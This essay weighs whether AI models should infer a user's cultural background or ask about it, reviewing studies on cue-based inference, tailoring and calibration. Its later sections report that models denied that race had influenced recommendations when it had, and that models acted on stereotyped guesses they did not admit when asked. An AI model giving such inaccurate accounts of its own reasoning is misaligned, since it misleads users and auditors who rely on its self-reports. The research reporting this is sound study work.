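# Should an AI model infer a user's cultural background or ask about it?

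## Why does it matter who is asking?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions from people all over the world. The best answer sometimes depends on the user's cultural background, meaning the religion, nationality, ethnicity or community whose practices and values bear on the question. Users often don't mention this background. A model may then guess it from a name, a dialect or a topic, ask about it, or answer without knowing it.

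Suppose a user who signs as Farid writes, "My father died this morning. What do I need to arrange this week?" He doesn't mention a religion or a country. Part of the answer depends on the law where his father died, which is the same for every family there. The rest depends on the family's tradition, and differences between traditions affect what he needs to do in the first few hours.

A week is far too long for a Muslim family. Burial should ideally take place within 24 hours, according to the University of Aberdeen's *Hamza's funeral*, a case story with commentaries by scholars. A ritual washing of the body and the funeral prayer come first. Men wash a man's body, so Farid may want to take part. Guidance from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, includes a son among those who should preferably lead the prayer. A Hindu family aims for cremation within three days. Relatives commonly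 bring the body home first so that others can visit, and the eldest son has particular duties. Christian practice varies by church. A Romanian Orthodox family, for example, might expect a *parastas* (a memorial service), *pomană* (food and alms given in the dead person's name) and *coliva* (a dish of sweetened boiled wheat). In a secular family, no rite sets the timetable, so Farid can spend the week on paperwork and on choosing a ceremony his father would have liked.

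If a model wrongly assumes Farid is Muslim, it sends a Christian or an atheist to the mosque on the morning of his father's death. If it wrongly assumes he is secular, he may lose the one day his family had to do things properly. The Aberdeen commentary on the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted many funerals, describes guilt among relatives who could not give the dead what they felt they owed them. But asking "What is your religion?" is a cold first reply to a man in Farid's position, and it delays the help he came for. Kleinman and Benson (2006), in *Anthropology in the Clinic*, warn doctors that patients and families can find attention to cultural difference intrusive and feel singled out by it. They still advise doctors to ask about ethnic identity and whether it matters to the patient.

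### Conventions, preferences and value conflicts

Few requests are as delicate as Farid's. Many depend only on conventions, such as units of measurement, currencies and date formats. Others depend on preferences, such as those in food or clothing. Farid's request involves a value conflict, in which people disagree about what is right, such as how to bury the dead, whom to marry or what a grown child owes a parent.

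In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) chose units for their experiments because they considered them "relatively safe" to adapt. Countries have standard units, so knowing the user's country is usually enough to choose the right one. A French cook who gets an oven temperature in Fahrenheit can see the mistake and ask again. But the researchers left Britain out of their questions about distance and room size, because Britons mix metric and imperial measures. Some mistakes can cause harm. The date 04/05 means 4 May in London and April 5 in Chicago, so a reader could misread it without noticing and miss a visa appointment.

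A user's cultural group is a much less reliable guide to their preferences. Kleinman and Benson give the example of the rule "Chinese eat pork, Jews don't", which fails because millions of Chinese people are vegetarians or Muslims, and one of the two authors is a Jew who loves pork. A menu that doesn't suit the user's taste is mostly an annoyance, and the user can correct it in a line. The mistake is more serious for someone who keeps halal or kosher, because food is also a matter of duty for them, so the line between preferences and value conflicts is not sharp.

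A wrong guess about a user's culture usually does the least harm when it concerns conventions, more when it concerns preferences, and the most in a value conflict. Users can see which unit a temperature is in, but they may not notice that advice to put their own happiness before their parents' wishes is based on a particular view of family. Value conflicts also affect other people, and some outcomes can't be undone, such as how a family held a funeral.

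Models' advice also seems to differ most from local values on some of the most personal questions. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, put ten dilemmas to three models on behalf of users from ten countries, and compared the advice with survey data on each country's values. On a five-point scale, the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and the gap reached about 1.8 points on arranged marriage and on women's careers after marriage. The exact sizes are somewhat uncertain because two other language models scored the advice, and the study used attitudes to divorce as a proxy for attitudes to arranged marriage.

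A gap between a model's advice and the average view in a user's country is not necessarily an error. A woman in India who asks whether to accept an arranged marriage may be asking because she doubts the custom. Advice that matched the national average would then favor her family's position over her own. When values conflict, even correct knowledge of a user's background does not settle the answer.

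### Cues, guesses and questions

A cue is anything in a conversation that makes one background more likely than another. It is explicit if the user states their background ("I am from France") and implicit if not. Miao and colleagues' test conversations included implicit cues such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac and a phone number in the French format. Farid gives one implicit cue, his name, which is Arabic in origin and used by both Christians and Muslims.

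A silent inference is a guess about the user's background that the model makes, and may act on, without saying so. Tailoring means changing an answer to fit the user's presumed or stated background. The two are separate steps, as a formula from the same researchers makes plain:

P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) · P(B | X), summed over every background B

Here X is the conversation, B a possible background and y an answer. The inference term, P(B | X), is how likely each background is, given what the user has written. The tailoring term, P(y | X, B), is how likely the model is to give each answer if that background is the true one. A model can be good at one and poor at the other, for example if it infers a user's country correctly but answers in the wrong units. The formula also omits how bad each wrong answer would be for Farid.

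Before answering, a model can ask the user a clarifying question to get information the request left out. This may be an identity question, about who the user is ("What is your religion?"), or a need question, about what the task requires ("Does the burial have to take place within a day?"). *CultureConverse* (2026), a test environment for assistants in East and Southeast Asia, makes the same distinction in its instructions for simulated users, who must not announce "I am a Muslim" but may say that the food needs to be halal.

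Asking what a user needs works in more cases than asking about their identity. A Christian planning lunch for Muslim colleagues needs halal food, but asking about the user's religion would have led the model to suggest the wrong menu. A stated need can still hint at identity, since most people who ask for halal food are Muslims.

### What country, religion and ancestry leave out

Researchers often reduce cultural background to country because country is easy to record. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) argue in *Does Country Equate with Culture?* that this works only if people within a country hold similar values and people in different countries hold different ones. Across 558 studies, they found that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. The data were questionnaire answers about values, and a practice such as burial may well follow group lines more closely than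 opinions do. Still, the result rules out treating nationality as a summary of someone's outlook. In *Whose Norms?*, a 2026 study of norms in people and models, people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, so a custom that looks settled to outsiders is often disputed within the country.

The same shortcut appears in tests of models' cultural abilities. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 of the standard tests and identified six recurring faults, including confusing nations with cultures and using a single annotator to represent a whole culture.

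A migrant's country of origin can be a very misleading guide to their religion. Hindus make up 79% of India's population but only 41% of the people who have left it, according to Pew Research Center's *The Religious Composition of the World's Migrants* (2024). Muslims are about 15% of India's population and 33% of its emigrants, and Christians about 2% and 16%, according to the BBC's *What migration reveals about religion in India*, which reports on the same research. The shares also vary by destination, and 61% of Indian immigrants in the United States are Hindu. Knowing that a user was born in India therefore supports quite different guesses about their religion if they live in Delhi than if they live in Chicago.

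Religion of upbringing is no more reliable a guide in many places. In Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions* (2025), a survey of 36 countries, 50% of adults in South Korea and 28% in the United States no longer identified with their childhood religion. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% still identified with theirs. In most of the countries, only very small shares of adults had joined or left Islam, but this doesn't necessarily make a guess about Farid safer. These are shares of all adults, so where few people are Muslim, the share who leave Islam will be small even if many Muslims leave.

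Even if a model correctly identifies a user's religion, it can't be sure which practices the user follows. Washing the dead is widespread among Muslims, but Carleton College's *Ghusl (Muslim Burials)* notes that no Muslim ritual is universal. Ancestry is an even weaker guide to practice. *Exploring the implicit meanings of 'cultural diversity'*, a review of 52 articles on medical education, cites the view that there is more variation within ethnic groups than between them.

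Kleinman and Benson describe a Mexican father in California who was not bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly. The clinicians attributed this to a radically different cultural understanding of illness. An anthropologist talked to him and found that he understood the disease and its treatment almost completely. He drove a bus for very low pay, often at night, and had no time for the appointments.

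Any of these gaps could apply to Farid. He may have converted to Christianity while his father remained a Muslim. He may have a Muslim father and a Catholic mother, who now disagree about the funeral. He may have given up religion at eighteen but still want every rite observed because his father would have wanted it. In each case, the practice that matters this week may be his father's rather than his own, so an honest answer to "What is your religion?" could mislead the model.

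Country and religion still have some value as evidence. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) calls such proxies "partial windows", which seems about right, because they change what is likely to be true of a person but leave out a good deal about them.

### Why ignoring background is not neutral

A model that disregards background and gives everyone the same answer still has to choose what to put first and what to leave out. If it tells Farid to compare funeral directors and pick a convenient date, its answer suits a family that is free to choose the date. A model's default is the culture its answers reflect when the conversation contains no cues about the user's background.

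A model's defaults are often hard to notice because its answers just look general. Baluta (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in six languages how to honour an elderly relative who had died. The Romanian answers named none of the Orthodox rites, and Baluta judged that the advice would have suited any Western European setting equally well. The answers did differ slightly by language. The Romanian ones mentioned the dead person's faith in the first point, while the German ones put religious observance in the middle of a list. These findings rest on one expert's reading of three runs per language, and the question was broad enough to invite a broad answer. Farid, though, would urgently need the kind of detail these answers left out.

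Tests on other subjects also find that a model's answers to neutral prompts reflect some places more than others. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), descriptions of street scenes under a neutral prompt were most similar to those written from European and North American viewpoints. A model's defaults can also mix conventions from different countries. Without cues, the models that Miao and colleagues tested named the United States more often than any other country, when they named one, but they mostly gave measurements in metric units and prices in dollars.

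*From Bias to Positionality* (2026) concludes that "bias" is the wrong word because it implies a neutral point from which the model has strayed. The paper argues that a model always answers from some position, shaped by its training text, its human raters, its developer's written rules and the conversation itself. It contrasts this with Neuman's more hopeful idea that models offer a view from everywhere because they contain representations of so many identities. Even if a model can describe a dozen kinds of funeral, it has to choose which one to put first in its reply to Farid.

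Even so, tailoring isn't necessarily the right response. Miao and colleagues warn that too much of it can perpetuate stereotypes, overlook people with two cultures and trap users in echo chambers. A default answer at least doesn't single Farid out because of his name.

### Four ways to answer

A model can give Farid its default answer without presuming anything about him, but that answer fails him if his family needs a burial by tomorrow.

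The model can guess from his name that he is Muslim. If it is right, he gets the most urgent advice at once, without having to explain himself. If it is wrong, he may not learn why he got that answer, because the model hasn't stated an assumption he could correct.

The model can ask about the user's identity or about what the user needs. A good question could prevent the worst mistakes, but it would delay the answer and might cause some hurt. Models already differ in how readily they ask, and the same model can differ between languages. When Baluta gave Claude the ambiguous message "They said it would be better if we didn't come. What should we do?", Claude asked for more context in all three German runs, but in the Italian runs it chose one interpretation without saying so and gave advice.

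The model can also answer without inferring Farid's background or asking about it. NMFAS's *Expected Death at Home*, a British guide for Muslim families, lists six steps from the death to the burial. The first four include confirming the death, obtaining the doctor's certificate and registering the death, which apply to any family in Britain. Only the fifth, the washing, shrouding and prayer, is specifically Muslim. A reply could start with the common steps, then add that some traditions call for burial within a day and that, if his father's does, Farid should telephone his father's religious community now. This reply would be longer than a tailored one, and Farid would have to find the part that applies to him on a morning when he may have little patience for reading.

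## How accurately can a model guess a user's background?

A guess about Farid's religion should depend on how common each religion is among the model's users, which is called the base rate, and on how much more common his name is in one religion than in the others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the base rate with the evidence from his name.

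Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of a model's users are Muslim, and that the name Farid is 20 times as common among Muslims as among everyone else. The probability that a user called Farid is Muslim is then:

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9) = 69%

Suppose that 10,000 users include 1,000 Muslims, 20 of whom are called Farid, and 9,000 others, 9 of whom are called Farid. Then 20 of the 29 Farids, or 69%, are Muslim. If only 2% of users were Muslim, the name would be equally strong evidence, but the probability that a user called Farid is Muslim would fall to 29%, and the best single guess would be that he is not.

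A model rarely has a good estimate of the base rate, the share of its users who have a given background. That share is very different for a chatbot on a Jordanian hospital's website than for one run by a Norwegian phone company, and the name Farid doesn't indicate which one the user is on.

A second cue can raise the probability further, but often by less than it seems to. In the 10% example, the odds that Farid is Muslim are 20 to 9, or 69%. Suppose he also opens with an Arabic greeting that is ten times as common among Muslim users as among other users. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 200 to 9, or 96%, but this is correct only if the greeting is also ten times as common among Muslims called Farid as among other Farids. A Christian called Farid probably speaks Arabic too, so the ratio among Farids may be smaller. If Farids of every religion use the greeting equally often, the probability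 stays at 69%.

### Clear national cues

Models do very well when the cues are strong. The evidence comes from CAPRI (Cultural and Pragmatic Response Inference), the dataset behind Miao and colleagues' experiments with units. It covers Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers collected 172 images, such as a thermometer or a chair for sale, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write three conversation templates for each, one for small talk, one for a request for information and one for a customer-support chat. They then filled two slots in each template with cues for each country, which produced 4,992 conversations. Each conversation ends with a question about the image, such as how much the chair costs.

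The conversations come in six versions with different amounts of information about the user:

- The final question alone.
- A whole conversation with neutral phrases, such as "an online platform", in place of the cues.
- A conversation that stops after the first cue.
- A conversation that stops after the second cue.
- A whole conversation with both cues.
- The neutral conversation plus a statement such as "I am from France".

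In one customer-support chat, the cue is the user's name, which is Antoine for the French user and James for the American. Other cues include postcodes, date formats, newspapers and mains voltage.

The researchers then tested separately whether the model could infer a user's country and whether it could tailor an answer to that country. For the first, they asked the model which country the user was from. For the second, they had it answer the user's question and checked whether the unit or currency suited that country.

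Without cues, the models almost never named the intended country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and two made it almost perfect. They chose the right units 30–60% of the time without cues, because a model that always answers in metric will be right for most countries. But their accuracy on units improved much more slowly as cues were added, and with both cues it was still lower than their accuracy on countries. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model except Meta's Llama 3.2, which identified the country but still often used the wrong units.

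The models seemed to have the facts they needed but not to combine them. Letting them reason before answering helped. Telling them to work out the user's background first helped more, making them at least as accurate on units as on countries. Larger models benefited most. Miao and colleagues searched the written reasoning of Google's Gemma 4 models for an explicit link between the user's country and the choice of unit, and found one in 3% of cases for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. All the models in the study were fairly small or built for speed, so the strongest current models may have less of this problem. However, even the basic prompt asked for an answer suited to the user's cultural background, which few real users do.

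The results without cues are harder to interpret. Given only the final question, the models most often replied that the country was unknown, even though they were asked to name one and weren't given "unknown" as an option. But the larger of two models from Alibaba's Qwen family named the United States 94% of the time, while the smaller one declined to answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.2 also favoured the United States but sometimes named Japan, Britain or India.

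The 94% doesn't measure confidence, because a model that has to name one country will name the most likely one every time, even if it gives that country a probability of only 20%. The default mix of metric units and dollar prices doesn't fit an American user either, so it probably comes more from how the model usually answers each kind of question than from a guess about the user.

The language of a conversation is a strong cue. The researchers translated 63 conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese, and the larger Qwen model then identified the intended country almost every time, even with no other cue. When the conversation contained only the question, the model still gave 29% of the prices in dollars. The intended country for Portuguese was Brazil, so the test did not measure how well the model would do with a user in Lisbon. Subtler linguistic cues can also help. Miao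 and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a writer's choice among English synonyms hints at their native language.

The main limit on CAPRI's impressive figures is that the correct label is the country the cues fit, not the background of a real person. The researchers checked that people could read the cues by having annotators play the chatbot. These annotators had lived in the relevant country for at least five years, and they chose suitable units in 91% of the conversations. But a Moroccan student in Lyon might also have a French phone number and shop at Fnac. Guessing "France" would work well if she asked about an oven temperature, but poorly if she asked how to bury her father.

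### Weaker cues within one country

Cues to race in American English are much less obvious to models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) studied them with 14.8 million prompts. Each prompt asked for advice about health, pay or the law, and the user's race should have made no difference to the answer. In one, the user reports two days of unexplained weight loss and asks whether to see a doctor.

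The researchers signalled the user's race, Black or White, in four ways. They put a first name such as Tyrone in a note before the question, as if the model had stored it in memory. They translated the question into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They placed past dialogue before the question, taken from Black and White Americans' real conversations with a chatbot. In other cases, they stated the user's race outright in the note.

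They then asked three models to label the writer of each prompt as Black, White or Unknown. The table shows how often each model labelled the writer Black when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated outright | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Past dialogue (two collections) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

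GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, did best on names, but its score depended heavily on which list the names came from. It labelled 36% of users Black when the list included names like Jadarius and Tyquan, but only 9% when it included Jackson, Naomi and Natasha, which many White Americans also have. Past dialogue revealed almost nothing about users' backgrounds, which is unsurprising given topics such as converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power.

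The models also had different defaults. When a prompt had no cue, Llama and OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, nearly always answered White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered Unknown. Llama's default made its White labels nearly uninformative. In the tests with names, where half the users were White, 51–54% of the users it labelled White had a White name. It rarely labelled users Black, but it was right 73–87% of the time when it did.

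### Different cues, different answers

Tonneau and colleagues found that a Black-sounding name and a Black dialect often changed a model's advice in different ways, even though both point to the same group. For every prompt, they measured how far each cue shifted the model's answer from the one it gave without the cue. They then calculated how closely the shifts matched between cues, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

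Names from different lists matched almost perfectly, at about 0.99, although the lists shared few names. Names and explicit statements of race matched each other at about 0.84. Past dialogue matched the other kinds of cue at about 0.7, and dialect matched them at only about 0.49.

Black and White versions of the same kind of cue scored about 0.98, meaning that a name placed before a question changed the advice in nearly the same way whichever race it suggested. Miao and colleagues found something similar when they showed Gemini pictures of clocks and asked for the time of day. The first cue changed one answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries. So when an answer changes after a cue, the model may be responding to a longer or more personal prompt rather than to the user's group.

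Testing a model for bias with a single kind of cue is risky. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice tested, one cue appeared to favour Black users while another appeared to favour White users. An audit that used only one kind of cue would have differed from the majority of cues on which group was favoured 32% of the time. Dialect differed from the majority most often.

The model's guess about a user's race usually predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had signalled. They estimated the effect of each while holding the other and the prompt's reading difficulty constant. The guess had a detectable effect in seven of the nine combinations, and in all seven its effect was larger than that of the signalled race. GPT-5.2 recommended asking for $1,239 more in salary when it had labelled the user Black rather than White, while the signalled race made a difference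 of $238. Neither effect is large, since the model's average recommendations ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000 depending on the cue.

This happens because the model isn't told which race the researchers meant a name to signal. If they count Naomi as a Black name but the model infers that she is White, there is no reason for any assumptions it has about Black users to affect the advice it gives her.

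The link is only a correlation, because the models labelled users in one test and gave advice in another. Something in the wording could have influenced both. When the researchers also controlled for length, sentence structure, sentiment and politeness, the link remained clear in all but one of the combinations where they had first found it. But wording does have effects of its own. Reading difficulty predicted the advice in all nine combinations. OLMo never labelled a user Black because of dialect, yet its advice changed with dialect more than that of the other two models. GPT-5.2's guess about race made no detectable difference to its health and legal advice.

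### Why the two studies give such different results

A model can identify a user's country from one phone number and still get the race of a user called Tyrone wrong, largely because most first names are much weaker evidence than a phone number. A French mobile number is thousands of times as common among people in France as among people elsewhere, so a user who gives one is probably in France, even if very few of the model's users are.

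The scores also depend on how the studies count guesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are five White users for every Black user, and that a certain name is four times as common among Black users. The name raises the probability that the user is Black from 17% to 44%, which is a big change, but White is still the better single guess. A model that reasoned perfectly would label every user with that name White and would score zero in the table above. This can't explain all of the low scores, however, because names such as Jadarius are rare among White Americans and should have been enough to make Black the better guess.

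Studies differ in how they treat a model that answers "unknown". Miao and colleagues didn't offer that option, and counted it as a failure to name the country when models gave it anyway. Tonneau and colleagues did offer it, but told models to use it only if the text contained no meaningful signal at all, and otherwise to make their best guess. *DAIQ* (2025), which asks models to guess the demographics of people whose questions contain no explicit demographic information, treats any guess as overreach. Answering "unknown" would therefore lower a model's score in CAPRI and raise it in *DAIQ*.

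*DAIQ*'s rule seems right for labels but too strict for probabilities. If a question contains no cues, a model should not tell a user that they are White. It can still consider that most users in a certain country are White, as long as it also accounts for how many are not.

Models may also be less likely to offer a guess about race than about nationality, because developers train them to avoid racial profiling. If so, some of the low scores reflect this training rather than an inability to infer race, but the results don't distinguish between the two.

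### Guesses from full names

Models do much better when they see a full name and have to choose a group. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested models on voter records from Florida and North Carolina, where people state their own race when they register. The models were given the full name and county of 10,000 voters from each state, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Gemini 3.0 Flash identified the voter's group correctly about 84% of the time in both states.

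The usual statistical method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), works much like the Farid example. It uses the racial make-up of an area as the base rate and the voter's surname as the cue. With first and middle names added, it reached 78%. Leaving out the county barely affected Gemini, which still scored 83% in Florida. With the surname alone, its accuracy fell to 70%, so the rest of the name carries a lot of information.

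Religion is harder to guess, at least in Lebanon, where the voter roll records each person's sect. Dasanaike tested models on 500 voters from each of the seven largest sects. Gemini identified the right sect 66.5% of the time and the other models 45–56%, compared with 14% for random guessing. Gemini recognised 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters, whose names are very distinctive, but only 34% of Greek Catholics. These results are probably the best available evidence about someone like Farid, because Lebanese Muslims and Christians share many Arabic names.

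In an earlier version of the study, Dasanaike's *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Gemini identified 86% of Shia voters, whose names often include Hussein or Ali, 77% of Sunnis, and 55% of the Druze, a separate religious community. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, identified only 6% of the Druze. A model that only had to tell Muslims from Christians would presumably do better, since many of the mistakes must come from confusing similar churches. But these models had a full name and a locality, and Farid has given only his first name.

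In India, how much a name reveals about caste depends on the region. Gemini placed people in one of four official caste categories with 75% accuracy in land records from Bihar, where surnames often indicate caste. Its accuracy was 58% among village council heads in Rajasthan, where surnames often don't. Gemini's estimate of India's overall religious make-up was off by an average of only 0.3 percentage points. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in a total like this, so the small error is weak evidence of how often the model is right about one person.

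Newer models are not reliably better at this. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o in all four states where Dasanaike compared them. More reasoning can also reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% of voters right with reasoning switched off. With reasoning set to high, it got 33% right and labelled 91% of all the voters White. The extra reasoning may have led it to rely on the base rate. Most American voters are White, but only a quarter of the voters in this sample were.

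Equal-sized groups also make guesses about minorities look more reliable than they would be in practice. If half of all users were Muslim, a user named Farid in the earlier example would have a 95% chance of being Muslim, instead of 69% or 29%. A model could recognise the same share of Muslims in each case, but a much larger share of the people it labelled Muslim would not be Muslim when Muslims were rare.

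### Guesses from what people write

Most users don't give their full name and county, and a small amount of their writing reveals less than those details would. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had models guess people's characteristics from single Twitter/X posts, then checked the guesses against those people's survey answers. The posts came from a pool of 10,000 by 1,000 Americans.

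Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed race correctly for 79% of the posts it answered. Always answering White would have been equally accurate, since 79% of the authors were White. Claude guessed correctly for 96% of White authors, 17% of Black authors, 22% of Hispanic authors, and almost none of the Asian or mixed-race authors.

When guessing how religious the writers were, it also did no better than always giving the most common answer, "not religious". Gender was the clearest exception, with 69% accuracy against 54% for the most common answer. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to guess for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the characteristic.

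Guessing a user's background from a single post is hard, and a long history of posts on a site such as Reddit can reveal far more. Farid's message falls somewhere in between, because it is only two sentences long, but it is about a death and he signed it.

Limiting the answers a model can give can also cause errors. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used Kimi, a Chinese model, to infer people's religion, ethnicity and English proficiency from their conversations with chatbots, and compared its guesses with what the people had said about themselves. For religion, the model had to choose between Christian, Jewish, Muslim and no affiliation, so it could not have correctly identified a Hindu or a Buddhist, however clear the cues.

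### How far to trust a model's confidence

A model that is often wrong could still be useful if its confidence indicated which guesses were likely to be wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the guesses it makes with 70% confidence are right. Dasanaike checked this for GPT-4o on the Florida voters, using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer. GPT-4o was overconfident, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points, compared with 10 points for BISG.

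He reduced the gap to 3 points by training a simple statistical classifier on a model's labels. A developer could do something similar, but would need to know the true background of a sample of users to check that it had worked. Some commercial models, including the Gemini model that guessed most accurately, don't provide their probabilities.

A method that is well calibrated on average can still misclassify some people more often than others. BISG mislabels Black voters as White more often if they live in rich or well-educated neighbourhoods, because it relies on the racial make-up of the area. Language models nearly halved this bias for Black voters in three states, but didn't reduce it for Hispanic voters. When Dasanaike used his well-calibrated classifier to estimate gaps between racial groups, the true gap fell within the estimate's margin of error for five of the twelve gaps in turnout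 and income, and for none of the six in party registration.

*Who Gets Counted?* (2026), another study of guesses from names, reports a similar result. Adding language models' answers to calibrated BISG probabilities improved predictions of individuals' race, but the resulting estimates of differences between groups were more biased than those from uncalibrated BISG. Some of the added bias came from calibration, which increased bias even without a language model.

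For someone in Farid's position, the pattern of errors may matter more than how many there are. If 69% of Farids are Muslim and a model treats them all as Muslim, it will be right about most of them. But the Christian and atheist Farids will get the wrong answer every time they ask a question like this.

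## How do guesses from names change the answers, and do users want that?

A model could infer from Farid's name that he is Muslim and still give him the answer it gives everyone, because inferring a background and applying it are separate steps. Researchers can test whether a name changes the answer by asking a model the same question with and without the name. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this in *Presumed Cultural Identity* with 900 first names from 30 countries, treating each country as one culture.

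The researchers took 30 of the most popular names among Facebook users in each country, half of them men's and half women's. Each prompt began with a line giving the user's name, followed by a general question about food, clothing or traditions. Four open models answered, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered for half as many names. Another model judged whether each answer presumed that the user belonged to a particular culture. Suggesting mostly Korean dishes counted as presuming that the user was Korean, but mixing dishes from several countries did not count as a presumption.

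Models favour some cultures even when they have no name to go on, so the researchers subtracted this default:

adjusted score = share of answers presuming the culture with the name − share presuming it without the name

In the March 2025 preprint, the share rose when the prompt included a name, from 0.071 to 0.121 for questions about clothing and from 0.061 to 0.098 for questions about traditions. The adjusted score for clothing was therefore 0.05, or five more answers in every hundred.

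These averages combine countries with very different scores. Korean and Russian names had adjusted scores of about 0.4 to 0.5 in Llama. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and in some models their scores were below zero, so a user with an Irish name got fewer Irish suggestions than a user with no name. One likely reason is that the most popular Irish and Filipino names are common in many countries, whereas few people outside Korea have Korean names.

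Pawar and colleagues revised several of these figures in the version they published that November. In the new version, the share for clothing rose from 0.001 to 0.05 with a name. Korean and Japanese names had the strongest effects, and the effect was below zero for countries including Switzerland, Canada and Sweden. Without a name, the models favoured the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, whereas the preprint had reported mostly Japanese and Indian suggestions.

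A change in the judging probably explains much of this. For the published version, the researchers compared several sets of instructions for the judge and chose one that focused on the top suggestion in each answer. With those instructions, the judge agreed with human annotators on 91% of a sample of 300 answers. The preprint's defaults also look too high, because they add up to more than one presumed culture per answer over 30 countries, even though an answer that mixed cultures should have counted as presuming none. The effect of adding a name to a clothing question is about five percentage points in both versions, so it is more trustworthy than either default.

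The wording of the question also mattered. When the prompt included a name, questions with the word "tradition" produced a disproportionate share of the answers that presumed a culture. Farid would probably get a more tailored reply by asking which traditions to follow than by asking what to arrange.

### Names that several countries share

Farid's name is common in several countries, and models tailor their answers less when a name is ambiguous. They presumed a culture in 4% of answers when the name appeared in more than one country's list, compared with 7% for other names. When the user was called Ali, 7.3% of answers presumed Turkish culture, 4.7% Iranian, 3.5% Moroccan and 2.2% Egyptian. When the user was called Mark, 10.1% presumed US culture and less than 1% Canadian.

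Pawar and colleagues call this dominance of one country "flattening". To measure it directly, they had models list the possible countries for a name and then choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country. The figure was 55% for Brazil and Britain, and 22.5% for India.

Forcing a model to pick one country makes this look worse than it is, because the United States has about eight times as many people as Canada and is the better single guess for most names the two countries share. The harm comes when a model writes its answer as if that guess were certain.

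The researchers found that a first name alone can change a model's answer about customs. But they equated culture with country, so their results don't show how often a name like Farid leads a model to give Muslim funeral advice.

### Stated and implied race

People sometimes mention their background because they want a model to consider it, and sometimes they mention it only in passing. In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested whether models treat these cases differently. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. In each request, an imaginary user asked for advice on choosing an American university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

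Some users stated their race, for example by adding "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only mentioned something that people associate with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. For each answer, the researchers averaged the share of students or residents of the user's race across all the recommended places.

Stating a race raised this average considerably for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning something associated with the group raised it less, but consistently. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, and these were close to the recommendations for prompts with no cue. The default already suited White users, so other users had to disclose more to get recommendations that suited them equally well.

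A higher average is not bad in itself, since a student who says she is Black may well want to hear about historically Black universities. But stating a race could also severely narrow the options a user was given. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to users who said they were Black contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those that Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained more than half.

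The researchers also had the users ask, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only implied their race, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Their denials were unreliable. When Gemini told Black users race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were on average 17.8% Black, compared with 11.3% when the prompt contained no cue. When it answered yes, the average was 46.8%, so its answers were somewhat informative. But a model can base its answer only on the conversation, which doesn't include what it would have recommended to someone else.

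### Guesses that persist after the user states otherwise

Users can't always correct a wrong guess by stating their background. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. In some, the user began by stating their age, gender, race or social class. Over six rounds, the user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of some group, as miso soup is of Asian people.

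To measure what a model had inferred about a user, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the user's group from the model's internal activity. When users hadn't stated their race, the probe labelled them Asian in 7.4% of Gemma 2's conversations about neutral topics and 98.8% of its conversations about stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0% and 24.6%.

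The models rarely stated these guesses. When users asked directly, for example "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A model can act on a guess that it doesn't state when asked, which is a reason to be careful with the low scores that Tonneau and colleagues found when they asked models to label users by race.

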